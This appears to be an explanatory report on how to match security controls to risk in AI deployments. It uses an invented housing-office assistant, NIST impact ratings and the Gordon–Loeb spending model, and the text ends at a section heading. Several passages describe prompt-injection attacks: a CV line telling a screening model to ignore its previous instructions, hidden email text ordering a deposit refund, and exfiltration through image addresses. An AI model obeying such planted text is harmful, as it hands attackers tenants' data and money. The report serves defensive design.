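# Matching security controls to risk in AI deployments, and what public safety statements leave out

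## What is being protected and what a public safety statement is

An organisation that puts an AI model to work takes on a security problem with it. The model reads information that outsiders should not see, and it may also act on other computer systems. Many organisations now publish some account of how they handle this, and any such document, from a short web page to a long technical report, counts here as a public safety statement. Two claims recur in these documents. A city council might put them like this:

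> Our security controls are proportionate to the risk of each AI system we use. For security reasons, we do not publish the technical details of those controls.

Proportionality is the rule that the strength and cost of controls should follow the risk. An organisation that says its controls are proportionate is claiming to sort its uses of AI by how badly they could go wrong and to give the worse ones more protection. Readers do not learn how any particular system was rated or what protection it got, so they cannot check whether the controls match the risk. The claim can also be true when there is very little protection, because an organisation that rates its risk as low can keep its controls light.

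The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages the Australian government's debt, makes the claim almost word for word in its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, last updated in June 2026, where it writes that it "applies a proportionate approach to managing risks". It lists four controls. Staff may use only approved tools inside the Treasury's computer environment, they may not enter sensitive or market-sensitive information into public AI tools, a human oversees every AI-assisted output, and AI use must follow the agency's existing rules on security, privacy and records. The agency adds that it uses AI only for office productivity, not for decisions or services to the public, and admits that its performance measures are "basic" because the use is limited and low-risk. These details support a rough judgement that light controls suit this use, but they don't show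 whether software stops an employee from pasting a confidential document into a public chatbot or whether only a written policy forbids it.

A refusal to publish details reveals that they exist, and usually comes with a reason. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's defences against people who seek help from its Claude models with weapons of mass destruction. It opens with a notice that the public text is a "redacted version". According to the notice, the internal version has more detail on proprietary company information, "information that could enable threat actors", and analyses still in progress. Only the second of these reasons concerns security, and because the notice lists all three together, readers cannot tell from it which one explains a given omission.

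Some organisations withhold details because a security standard requires it. HITRUST, a body that certifies organisations' security, has drafted a requirement that organisations limit what they release about their AI systems' architecture, connected tools and built-in safety checkpoints. How much such details help an attacker is a separate question. Cryptographers have long held, under Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

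### An invented housing office

This report uses one invented example throughout, in three versions. A city housing office, which rents out and maintains public flats, gives its clerks an AI assistant.

In Version A, the assistant drafts letters from public guidance. For example, a clerk asks for a reply to a tenant who wants to know how to request a repair. The assistant finds the rule in the guidance on the city's website and writes a draft, which the clerk corrects and sends.

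Version B also reads tenants' case files. Its drafts are better because the assistant can see that this tenant has already reported the same leak twice. It can also see her income, her rent arrears and the doctor's note she sent to support a move to the ground floor.

Version C also reads incoming email, changes records and orders payments. For example, if a tenant writes that she has moved out and wants her deposit back, the assistant can update her file and order the refund.

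All three versions can use the same model, bought from the same company at the same price. They differ in what the office has connected to the model, so a tenant doesn't learn much from a statement that names only the model or its maker.

### The parts of a deployment

A deployment is an AI model in use for a particular purpose, with its data, connected software, users and settings. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. A housing office would normally rent access to the model, so the weights sit on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. The office writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input ("draft in plain English, never quote medical notes"). It also chooses the data sources: the guidance and, from Version B on, the case files. Connected tools let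 the assistant read from or act on other systems, and each connection is called an integration. User accounts determine which clerks may use the assistant and with what rights, and logs record what the assistant received, produced and did.

Security specialists group security failures under three headings. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it, integrity fails when someone or something wrongly changes information or behaviour, and availability fails when people cannot use the system when they need it. The table applies these headings to Version C.

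| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An intruder copies the weights and runs the model without its owner's restrictions | Someone plants false examples in the training data, and the model errs on one topic | The developer's service goes down and no drafts appear |
| System prompt | A user coaxes the assistant into repeating its instructions | An insider deletes the line about medical notes | A careless edit makes the assistant refuse every request |
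| Data sources | One tenant's arrears turn up in another tenant's letter | Someone alters the guidance, and letters cite a rule that does not exist | The case-file database goes offline |
| Connected tools | The email tool sends a file to an outside address | The payment tool refunds a deposit to the wrong bank account | A flood of junk requests holds up real refunds |
| User accounts | A stolen password opens every file that the clerk could open | An intruder changes records in the clerk's name | An attacker locks the staff out |
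| Logs | An intruder reads tenants' emails in the log | An intruder erases the traces of a theft | Logging stops, and nobody can reconstruct a disputed payment |

Several of these failures can happen without an attacker, and not all of them apply to every version. Version A draws only on public guidance, so its data sources contain nothing confidential. Integrity still matters there, because a letter that misstates the notice period before an eviction does harm even though its source is public. Version B adds files that must be kept confidential. Version C adds actions, including payments, which are harder to reverse than drafts.

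The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers much of the same material. Under the code, organisations keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them, and they grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. The code also recommends that developers log every change to system prompts and other model settings. Nobody can trace an intrusion without logs, but a full log of Version C would also be a second copy of the tenants' correspondence, which the office would have to guard too.

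### Risk, controls, configuration and prompt injection

Risk combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. A letter with last year's rent threshold in it is fairly likely and cheap to put right. A hundred deposits sent to a thief's account are much less likely and far more expensive, and the office might reasonably worry more about them. (Some schemes look first at the harm alone and give each system an impact level of low, moderate or high.)

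A security control is any measure that makes an attack or accident less likely or less harmful. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes management and operational safeguards in its definition of security controls, as well as technical ones. A rule that a clerk must approve every refund and a database permission that lets an AI assistant read files but not alter them are both controls. A list of "controls" in a public statement may therefore consist largely of policies and training, which can work well but depend on people following them.

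A deployment's technical configuration is its particular settings. Suppose the housing office requires a clerk's approval for refunds above 200 pounds. The approval rule is the control. The configuration includes the 200-pound threshold, the rights of the account the assistant uses to reach the payment system, and the version of the software that filters its email. An organisation can announce a control and keep its configuration private, so the two claims at the head of this section do not contradict each other. But the configuration often determines whether the control has any effect. If the threshold were 20,000 pounds, the office could publish the same sentence about human approval, but no clerk would ever see a refund. The UK code calls for a new review of the security risks when a setting or configuration option is added, at any stage in the system's life.

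Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the trick works, the model has treated data in the CV as a command.

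The post's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data separate. But a language model receives the system prompt, the clerk's request and the tenant's email as one run of text, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next. Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking which passages are data or by training the model to give priority to its real instructions. David C still thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent it, and advises designers to limit the damage instead. If a model can operate tools, designers should plan for whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

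This makes the housing office's Version C a different sort of system from the other two. Anyone can send it an email, and that email might contain an instruction, hidden in white text, to change a tenant's bank details and refund her deposit. Version B is also exposed, since case files contain letters and scanned documents from tenants. But a successful injection there produces a strange draft, which a clerk has a chance to notice before anything is sent.

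### Who writes public safety statements, and for whom

A company's web page on its use of AI is the least standardized kind of public safety statement. The company writes it mainly for customers and chooses what to include. RadarFirst, a software company, names the model in its products (Claude 4.0 Sonnet) and the Amazon service that hosts it, so customers know which product to look up. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, ProvenPM says it limits itself to "low-risk use cases" and assesses each one against the ten guardrails of a voluntary Australian standard, but it doesn't explain what it counts as low risk.

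Government agencies write AI transparency statements for the public. Australia has made them compulsory for most central government bodies, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, an agency gives "clear, high-level information" about how it uses and governs AI, including its safeguards, but need not list individual uses. In November 2025, Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of the bodies covered and found 101 statements but none for 72 of the bodies (*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, 2026). The median statement was 498 words, about a ninth as long as the median privacy policy in their comparison set of popular mobile apps.

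Most of the safety information in a public safety statement may have little to do with security. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025, updated August 2026) describes in some detail how staff review AI-generated drafts, the public does not deal with the AI directly, and a committee of senior executives oversees its use. It mentions cyber security in only part of one sentence, as something the department considers along with privacy and record-keeping. Human review protects against wrong or biased drafts, but it does much less against someone who steals a clerk's password.

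The company that trained a model publishes a system card, normally at launch, to report on the model's tests and safeguards. Its readers are mostly researchers, business customers, journalists and officials. These reports can be quite specific without revealing settings. Anthropic's safeguards report, which is similar to a system card, is redacted but still includes results from a public contest to break earlier versions of the company's filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first forbidden question, four did so on all eight.

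Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, may also publish a safety framework. This is a standing policy for all their advanced models, not a report on one of them. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, describes these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as protocols for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art AI at an acceptable level, and lists twelve developers that have published one. Regulators now read these frameworks too. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of a Californian law and a European code of practice.

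In that framework OpenAI, like AOFM, refers to safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". The risks OpenAI means include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It would protect unreleased model weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and a rule that several people must approve access, though it does not specify how many people or how the monitoring is configured. AOFM means the risks of office software. Although the two documents use nearly the same phrase, a reader who applied one document's standard to the other would badly misjudge what it requires.

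A tenant who wanted to know how safe Version C is might well have three of these documents to read: the housing office's page, the system card for the model it rents, and the model developer's safety framework. The developer's two documents would cover the weights and the model's behaviour under test. They could hardly describe the permission to order refunds, because the housing office granted it. The office's page has only 500 words of general description, which leaves little room to explain how it did so.

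## Rating a deployment by use, data, connections and possible harm

Before the housing office can give the riskier versions of its assistant more protection, someone has to identify them. That person needs to know what each version is for, what data it can reach, which systems it connects to, and what could happen if its security failed.

### The four factors

The use case is the easiest to find out. It covers what the assistant does, who uses it, and what happens to the things it writes. The office will have a written description of the purpose, but a sample of real requests is better evidence, because clerks who find that the assistant writes good repair letters will soon try it on eviction notices. Use affects both impact and likelihood. Mistakes in some letters harm tenants more than mistakes in others. An internal assistant has perhaps twelve clerks who could misuse it or lose their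 passwords, whereas anyone can attack a chatbot on the city's website.

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, largely by use. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) gives an example of each: social scoring is unacceptable, a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk, a chatbot is limited-risk, and a classifier that doesn't interact with people in a non-sensitive field is low-risk. But the use case doesn't distinguish the housing office's three versions, because on paper all of them are assistants for clerks who deal with tenants.

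For data, the office has to establish what the assistant can read and who wrote it. It can establish what the assistant can read by checking the permissions of the assistant's account, which may be much wider than anyone intended. If the account can open 8,000 case files, the office should count all 8,000, even if the clerks need only thirty a day. A leak has more impact if the files are sensitive, and an attack is more likely if the assistant reads text from outsiders, which may contain a prompt injection.

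Integration covers which other systems the assistant can reach. For each connection, the office needs to know whether the assistant can only read or can also change records, send messages or pay money, and whose permissions it uses. The connection's settings are better evidence than the supplier's brochure, and a trial run with a fake tenant is better still. A connection can raise both likelihood and impact. For example, a link to the mailbox lets strangers send text to the model, and a link to the payment system means a successful attack can cost money.

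The last factor is possible harm, which covers who would suffer, how badly, and whether the damage could be undone. Some of the evidence is in the number of tenants and the sums in the deposit account, and the staff who would have to repair the damage probably know the rest. This factor concerns only impact, but rating it depends on the other factors, because nobody can judge how much harm a stolen password could do without knowing which files and payment systems it gives access to.

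### How US agencies turn the answers into a level

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, sets out the US government's method for rating a system. Federal agencies must use it for everything except classified information and national security systems. A city may adopt it voluntarily.

The rater lists the types of information in the system and judges, for each type, how much harm would follow if its confidentiality, integrity or availability failed. There are three levels:

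- Low means a limited adverse effect. The organisation still does its main work, though noticeably less well, and any financial loss or harm to people is minor.
- Moderate means a serious effect. The main work suffers significantly, or there is significant financial loss, or people come to significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation can't perform one or more of its main functions, or it suffers a major financial loss, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

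NIST counts a loss of privacy as harm to individuals. It sets no monetary thresholds, so each organisation decides what separates a significant financial loss from a major one.

The system then gets the highest rating of any information in it, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's example is a power plant that controls the electricity supply of a large military installation. Its sensor data does not need to be confidential, but rates high for integrity and availability. Its routine office paperwork rates low on all three. The system is therefore rated low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could also learn how the control system works.

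A second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), reduces these three values to one:

> system's impact level = highest of (confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The power plant is therefore a high-impact system. NIST's reason for using the highest value is that the three kinds of failure depend on one another. For instance, an intruder who alters account permissions has damaged integrity and can then use those permissions to read confidential files. The impact level determines which minimum set of controls an agency starts from.

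This rating measures only impact. NIST tells agencies to combine it with information about threats and weaknesses when they assess risk. Agencies must set the rating before they choose controls. For the housing office, this means rating Version C as if the rule about approving refunds did not exist. Otherwise the rule could lower the rating, and the lower rating could justify dropping the rule.

### Rating the three versions

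Suppose the office manages 8,000 flats and holds an average deposit of 900 pounds on each, or 7.2 million pounds in all. Suppose also that the case-file database and the mailbox keep working when the assistant stops.

This rating assumes that clerks use Version A only for routine matters such as repairs and parking, and that they type nothing private into it. The guidance it reads is public and doesn't need to be kept confidential. NIST allows "not applicable" for a type of information but not for a whole system, because every system has its own passwords and settings, so Version A's confidentiality impact is rated low. If someone tampers with the guidance, some tenants receive a wrong letter about a repair and later a correction, so the integrity impact is low. The availability impact is also low, because clerks can write the letters themselves if the assistant breaks down.

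Version A's rating depends heavily on the assumption that its letters are routine. In NIST's own example, public information on a web server is rated moderate for both integrity and availability. Version A's integrity would also be moderate if it drafted letters about evictions, because a wrong date could make a tenant miss her chance to appeal.

Version B adds the case files. A leak would expose the incomes, arrears and medical notes of up to 8,000 households, which would be serious and irreversible. That makes confidentiality moderate, provided that a leak would not put anyone's life in danger. We therefore assume that the files of tenants who have fled violent partners are in a separate system that the assistant can't reach. If it could reach even one of those tenants' addresses, a leak could lead to a killing, and confidentiality would be high. Integrity rises to moderate because Version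 B's letters mention money, and an error could lead a tenant to pay arrears she doesn't owe. Availability stays low.

For Version C, assume the assistant's account is allowed to refund any tenant's deposit. Confidentiality stays moderate, since the case files are the same and the emails are about as sensitive. Integrity is high, because someone who controlled the assistant could send deposits to their own account and overwrite the records of who lives where and who owes what. The office could lose millions, and it could not reliably collect rent or make refunds, which are among its main functions, until it had rebuilt the records. Availability is moderate, because reports of burst pipes arrive by email and might sit unread for a weekend if the assistant stopped.

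| Version | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts from public guidance | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| B: also reads case files | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| C: also reads email, changes records, orders payments | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |

The method is weaker for Version C because FIPS 199 rates the information in a system, not what the system can do with it. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that programs could have ratings too, but for simplicity it assumes that the worst case for the information covers them. That assumption works for a database, but with an assistant that acts, the rater has to remember to list payment orders and bank details as a type of information. A rater who listed only "tenant files and emails" might well have rated the system moderate.

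### What the single level leaves out

The table shows that Version C's rating rises to high entirely because of integrity, and that confidentiality is no worse than in Version B. The office should therefore focus on what the assistant can change and pay. A manager who sees only the last column would miss this and might reasonably respond by encrypting the case files more strongly. Encryption helps if a thief steals a disk or listens in on the network. It would not stop the main danger, an attacker talking the assistant into ordering a refund, because the assistant has to read the files in decrypted form to do its job and is authorized to order refunds.

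For this reason it makes sense to keep the three values next to the overall level. The rules for US national security systems already do something like this. According to a note in NIST's glossary entry *high-impact system*, they do not adopt the step that takes the highest of the three.

### Why connections need a question of their own

Some abilities are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. If an assistant reads private files but nothing written by outsiders, an attacker has no way to give it instructions. An attacker can put instructions in an email to an assistant that reads strangers' messages, but has no way to benefit from them if the assistant can't send or change anything.

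In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make it send him the private data. Willison lists cases that researchers had reported in products from Microsoft, GitHub, Google, OpenAI and others. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data got out. But they can't do this for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers, because the dangerous combination exists only in that customer's deployment. Willison also puts little trust in filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording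 his message until it gets through.

Version B has two of Willison's ingredients: private files, and untrusted text in the letters that tenants have sent in over the years. It could also have the third, a route out for data, which can be easy to miss because Version B doesn't send anything. Willison points out that a tool can also pass on data by loading an image or offering a link to click. If Version B's drafting window displays images from the web, an instruction hidden in an old letter might make the assistant write a tenant's income into the address of an image, and the window would deliver it to whoever runs that web server. Version B's impact level would still be moderate, but a leak would be much more likely than the office thought.

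Willison's warning is about stolen data. It doesn't cover an assistant that reads email and orders refunds but sees nothing private, though an attacker could still use that assistant to empty the deposit account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, does cover this case, because it widens private data to include sensitive systems and outside communication to include any change the assistant makes. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have no more than two of the three properties within one session, which ends when the model starts afresh without the earlier text. If a task needs all three, the assistant should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

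Version C has all three. One of Meta's suggested remedies for an email assistant is to let it read only messages from trusted senders, but this would be of little use to an office that has to hear from 8,000 tenants. Removing the assistant's access to case files would make its replies worse. The remaining options are to require human approval or limit the actions the assistant can take.

It is easy to read too much into the rule. Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's repost *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe". But Meta warns in its text that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user clicks through a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not cover excessive permissions or the assistant's own mistakes. Version B has only two of the properties when web images are switched off, yet a planted instruction could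 still produce a letter telling a tenant to pay her arrears into a thief's account. Meta counts misinformation in an assistant's answer among the less serious results of prompt injection, but it could cost that tenant a month's rent. The result under both rules is also the same whether an assistant can reach one case file or 8,000. The rules are useful for identifying a dangerous combination, but the office still needs the impact rating to know how much damage that combination could do.

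Connections can spread damage even without prompt injection. Companies use Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, to deal with customers, and they can link it to their own customer databases. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift access tokens, the digital keys that let one program into another, to copy data from these companies. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, dates the theft from the companies' Salesforce databases to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The intruder got in with the stolen tokens, not through a flaw in Salesforce's own platform.

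Drift could connect to 58 outside products, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. The article also reported Google's estimate that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. In The Record's later report, *Salesloft*, Larsen spoke of at least 700 victims. SecurityWeek noted that Salesloft itself gave no figure, so the number is one investigator's count and probably a rough one. More than a dozen of the affected companies sell security products. The intruder mostly took information from customer support tickets, but the Canadian investment service Wealthsimple reported that the stolen data included its customers' government IDs and social insurance numbers.

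How much a company lost depended on what it had connected to Drift. The intruder also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Larsen and colleagues say he could have reached only accounts that someone had specifically linked to Drift. A company that judged Drift by its use, as a chat window for customers' questions, might well have rated it low risk. If it had started from the list of connections, it would have found that Drift had standing access to its customer database.

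### Whether a second rater would agree

Several of the ratings above could have been different. Version A is rated low because the office doesn't use it for evictions, and Version B is rated moderate because some files are kept elsewhere. Another rater might not share those assumptions, or might think that losing a few million pounds would be bad for a city but not catastrophic.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares two assessors' scores for the strength of 30 security controls in AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores matched for 18 controls, differed by one point for 11 and differed by more for one. That may be consistent enough for scoring controls, but if people rated impact with the same consistency, one assessor could treat Version C as moderate and another as high. Disagreements clustered around controls that documents described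 but for which the assessors found no dedicated evidence in the system, which is another reason to check a system's settings before relying on its documentation.

Software security offers a larger comparison. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, studied a popular scheme that scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. They asked 196 of its users to assess common flaws and found that the users answered several of the scheme's questions inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 volunteers from the same group assessed the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. Work experience explained less of the error than the wording of the scheme did. An assessment took about five minutes on average, and 30% of the users had never read the documentation. (Most of them, 80%, still found the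 scheme useful.)

Wunder and colleagues focused on questions that an outsider can answer without knowing where the software runs. In a preliminary survey, raters had struggled to judge the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability because they didn't know what data was at stake. A housing office rating its own assistant knows this or can find out, so it may do better than these figures suggest.

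Better information won't settle every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI in mental health, and their agreement was poor on every factor. Single-rater reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement, was below 0.40 throughout and only 0.087 for the factor covering boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. They disagreed mainly because they held different views of what an AI should do at all, so clearer instructions would not have helped much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over repeated rounds, and they also continued to disagree about severity, more so for risks with no historical record. It proposes a further study to agree on anchors, which are fixed examples of each level of harm.

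Legal categories raise similar problems. Schnitzer and colleagues had 78 employees of a very large company sort AI systems into the AI Act's risk levels using a web tool. The participants struggled with the legal definitions and the law's scope. Clear explanations and practical examples made the task significantly easier.

None of these studies had people assign impact levels to whole AI deployments, so they apply to the housing office only indirectly. They suggest that a neighbouring level is often defensible and that anchors are worth writing. The office could decide in advance, for instance, that any loss above 500,000 pounds is major. Two people could then rate each version separately, write down their assumptions and compare them. When the assessors in the study of 30 controls could not settle a case, they recorded the lower strength. The cautious choice for impact is the higher level,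 although an office that always chose it would pay for protection it didn't need.

### When a rating goes out of date

Even a rating that everyone agrees on describes the deployment only as it was on the day it was rated. Suppose the office rates Version B as moderate in January. In March, someone in the IT department connects the shared mailbox so that clerks no longer have to copy and paste emails. In June, someone else adds the payment tool because refunds have been slow. Neither change is a large project, and neither affects the model or the assistant's name on the city's website. By July the office is running Version C, but still uses the moderate rating it gave Version B in January.

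Changes like these are becoming easier to make. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets users combine tools from different sources, and Willison objects that it encourages them to do so. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of Meta's three properties they involve, so that software could block an action or ask for approval when a combination breaks Meta's rule. This check would catch the payment tool in June if the declarations were accurate and someone had switched the check on.

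Until then the office needs a list of events that trigger a new rating. Under the UK code, every new setting would be on that list, and NIST requires federal agencies to assess risk periodically and to authorise a system's connections along with the system. For the housing office, the list would include any new connection or data source, any wider permission on an existing one, a new group of users, and a new kind of letter. It should also include incidents, even those at a supplier. Salesloft first indicated that only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce were affected, but within days Google told all Drift customers to treat every connection as potentially compromised.

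The office should also check a tool's connection after it stops using the tool. Investigators found that one Drift victim may have been a former customer, but they had not confirmed this when CyberScoop reported the case. If the victim was a former customer, a key to its data still worked after it stopped using the product.

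## How much protection a possible loss justifies

The ratings rank Version C above Version B, but they don't show how much more the housing office should spend on it. Economists usually start from expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by the damage it would do. If an attack on Version B has a 50% chance of succeeding and would do £1 million of damage, the expected loss is £500,000. The office shouldn't pay more than that to prevent the attack, and it should usually pay much less, because security spending rarely eliminates the chance of a breach and each extra pound tends to achieve less than the one before.

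### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this reasoning into a model that economists still build on. An organisation chooses its extra security spending, z, to make this quantity as large as possible:

> (v − S(z,v))L − z

- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the organisation spends nothing extra.
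- S(z,v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the organisation has spent z.
- L is the potential loss. Gordon and Loeb obtain it by multiplying the damage from a breach by the probability that anyone attacks in the first place. The example below assumes that an attack is certain to come, so L is simply the damage.

The spending lowers the probability of a breach by v − S. Multiplying this reduction by L gives the expected loss avoided, and subtracting z gives the net benefit. The model covers only spending beyond the passwords, firewalls and IT staff the organisation already has.

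To get numbers out of it, the office needs to know how S falls as z rises. One of the forms that Gordon and Loeb use is, in its simplest version:

> S = v / (αz + 1)

Here α measures how much security a pound buys. If v is 0.5 and α is 0.00001 per pound, the first £100,000 cuts the probability of a breach from 50% to 25%, and the next £100,000 cuts it only to about 17%.

Suppose also that a successful attack would cause £100,000 of damage in Version A, mostly in staff time. In Version B it would cause £1 million, or £125 for each of the 8,000 households. In Version C it would cause £10 million, which is the £7.2 million in deposits plus the cost of rebuilding the records. All these inputs are invented. Giving the three versions the same v is also unrealistic, since Version C is much easier to attack than Version A, but it isolates the effect of the loss.

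The office should keep spending as long as another pound prevents more than a pound of expected loss. Differentiating the expected loss avoided with respect to z gives the value of that next pound:

> vαL / (αz + 1)²

At the best level of spending this equals 1, so:

> (αz + 1)² = vαL
>
> z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If vαL is 1 or less, even the first pound saves no more than it costs, so the best extra spending is zero. Version A falls in this range, since its vαL is 0.5 and the first pound would save 50p. For Version B, vαL is 5 and z is (√5 − 1)/0.00001, or about £124,000. For Version C, vαL is 50 and z is about £607,000.

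| Version | Loss (L) | Expected loss before extra spending | Best extra spending | Breach probability afterwards | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100,000 | £50,000 | £0 | 50% | £50,000 |
| B | £1 million | £500,000 | £124,000 | 22% | £224,000 |
| C | £10 million | £5 million | £607,000 | 7% | £707,000 |

Version C's loss is ten times Version B's, but it justifies only about five times the spending, because the formula contains the square root of the loss. With these inputs, a loss of £200,000 or less justifies no extra spending. So an office that adds nothing to Version A's existing security may be acting proportionately.

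The last column shows that Version C's expected loss is still more than three times Version B's, even after the office has spent the best amount on each version. Spending in proportion to risk doesn't make a dangerous deployment as safe as a lower-risk one.

### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

The best spending is about 25% of the original expected loss for Version B and 12% for Version C. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of S, the best spending always stays below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. In the family used here, they raise the denominator αz + 1 to a power β of at least 1. The largest share of the expected loss that is ever worth spending is then:

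> (β / (β + 1))^(β + 1)

This gives 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2. It approaches 37% as β grows but never reaches it.

According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently extended the result to every log-convex S. This means that each extra pound removes the same share of the remaining breach probability as the previous pound, or a smaller one. The result also requires that new security have no fixed start-up cost. If the office must buy an expensive licence before a tool does anything, the total could rise above 37%.

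Exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose each pound spent on Version B lowers the breach probability by the same amount, until £400,000 brings it to zero. Every pound then saves £1.25, so the office should spend the whole £400,000, which is 80% of the expected loss. Returns can also start low and then rise. Monitoring software, for example, may be of little use until the office hires someone to read the alerts. The best spending may then jump from nothing to a large sum once the vulnerability passes some point. Even with steadily diminishing returns, the best spending can exceed the ceiling if a finite sum removes the risk altogether. Disconnecting the payment tool from Version C would remove the risk of refund fraud, and the office might reasonably accept a lot of inconvenience to achieve that.

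In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, the best amount to spend first rises with vulnerability and then falls. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, it is zero when vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. A highly vulnerable secret can be so hard to keep that affordable precautions barely help. They mention a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, which so many people might leak that monitoring them all would cost too much.

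This is a problem for the phrase "proportionate to the risk", because a control is justified by the loss it would prevent, which can be small even when the risk is large. Filters against prompt injection may be an example. Spending another £100,000 on Version C's filter might achieve very little against an attacker who can keep rewording his email.

### Spending less by connecting less

The office could instead reduce L, which Gordon and Loeb hold fixed. With the spending in the table, Version C costs the office about £1.31 million in security and remaining expected loss. If a cap on refunds and record changes limited the worst loss to £1 million, that total would fall to about £347,000. The cap is therefore worth having unless the resulting slower service and extra work cost the office more than about £967,000.

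Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on securing it. The best security spending is again zero below a threshold and grows with a square root above it. But if breaches are very costly, a firm can be better off using AI less when a more capable AI model becomes available. This happens when the firm gives the better model wider access to data and systems, so that the possible damage grows faster than the benefit.

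Choi presents that link between capability and access as an assumption about poorly governed firms, not a fact about AI. If the office rented a better model for Version A without connecting it to anything new, the result wouldn't apply. The assumption may often be realistic, though. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

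### Losses that fall on other people

In Gordon and Loeb's model, L is the loss to the organisation that does the spending. This is a serious flaw if the model is used to tell the public how much security is enough. Suppose the office would bear only £150,000 of the £1 million loss in Version B, for staff time, letters and legal advice. The tenants would bear the rest through fraud, distress and the exposure of their medical notes. The best extra spending is £124,000 if the office counts everyone's loss, but if it counts only its own, vαL falls to 0.75 and the best extra spending is zero.

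The office's arithmetic would be correct, and it could sincerely call its controls proportionate. Economists call harms like these externalities. The US Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead private firms to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity. Gordon and Loeb list externalities among the things their model leaves out.

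The most direct remedy is to add the tenants' losses to L. A public body has good reason to do this, since it exists to serve the people who would be harmed. But someone has to put a price on a leaked doctor's note, and an office short of money will be tempted to set it low.

Liability can give the office a reason to prevent tenants' losses without relying on its goodwill, because any losses tenants recover in court become the office's own. How well this works depends on how often people sue and win. Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021), in *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*, looked for compensation awarded under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, whose Article 32 deals with security. In data up to August 2020, they found no award for a breach of Article 32 alone. They found 13 cases about other parts of the law, of which eight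 ended with no compensation and the other five averaged about €1,700. These figures wouldn't include private settlements, and courts may have become more generous since, but on this evidence liability moved only a small part of people's losses onto the organisations responsible.

A regulator can also set minimum standards that apply regardless of an organisation's own calculations. An office that would choose to spend nothing on Version B must still meet the minimum. But a uniform minimum will be too strict for some deployments and too lax for others, and the regulator needs some estimate of the total harm to set it sensibly.

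### Rare and very large losses

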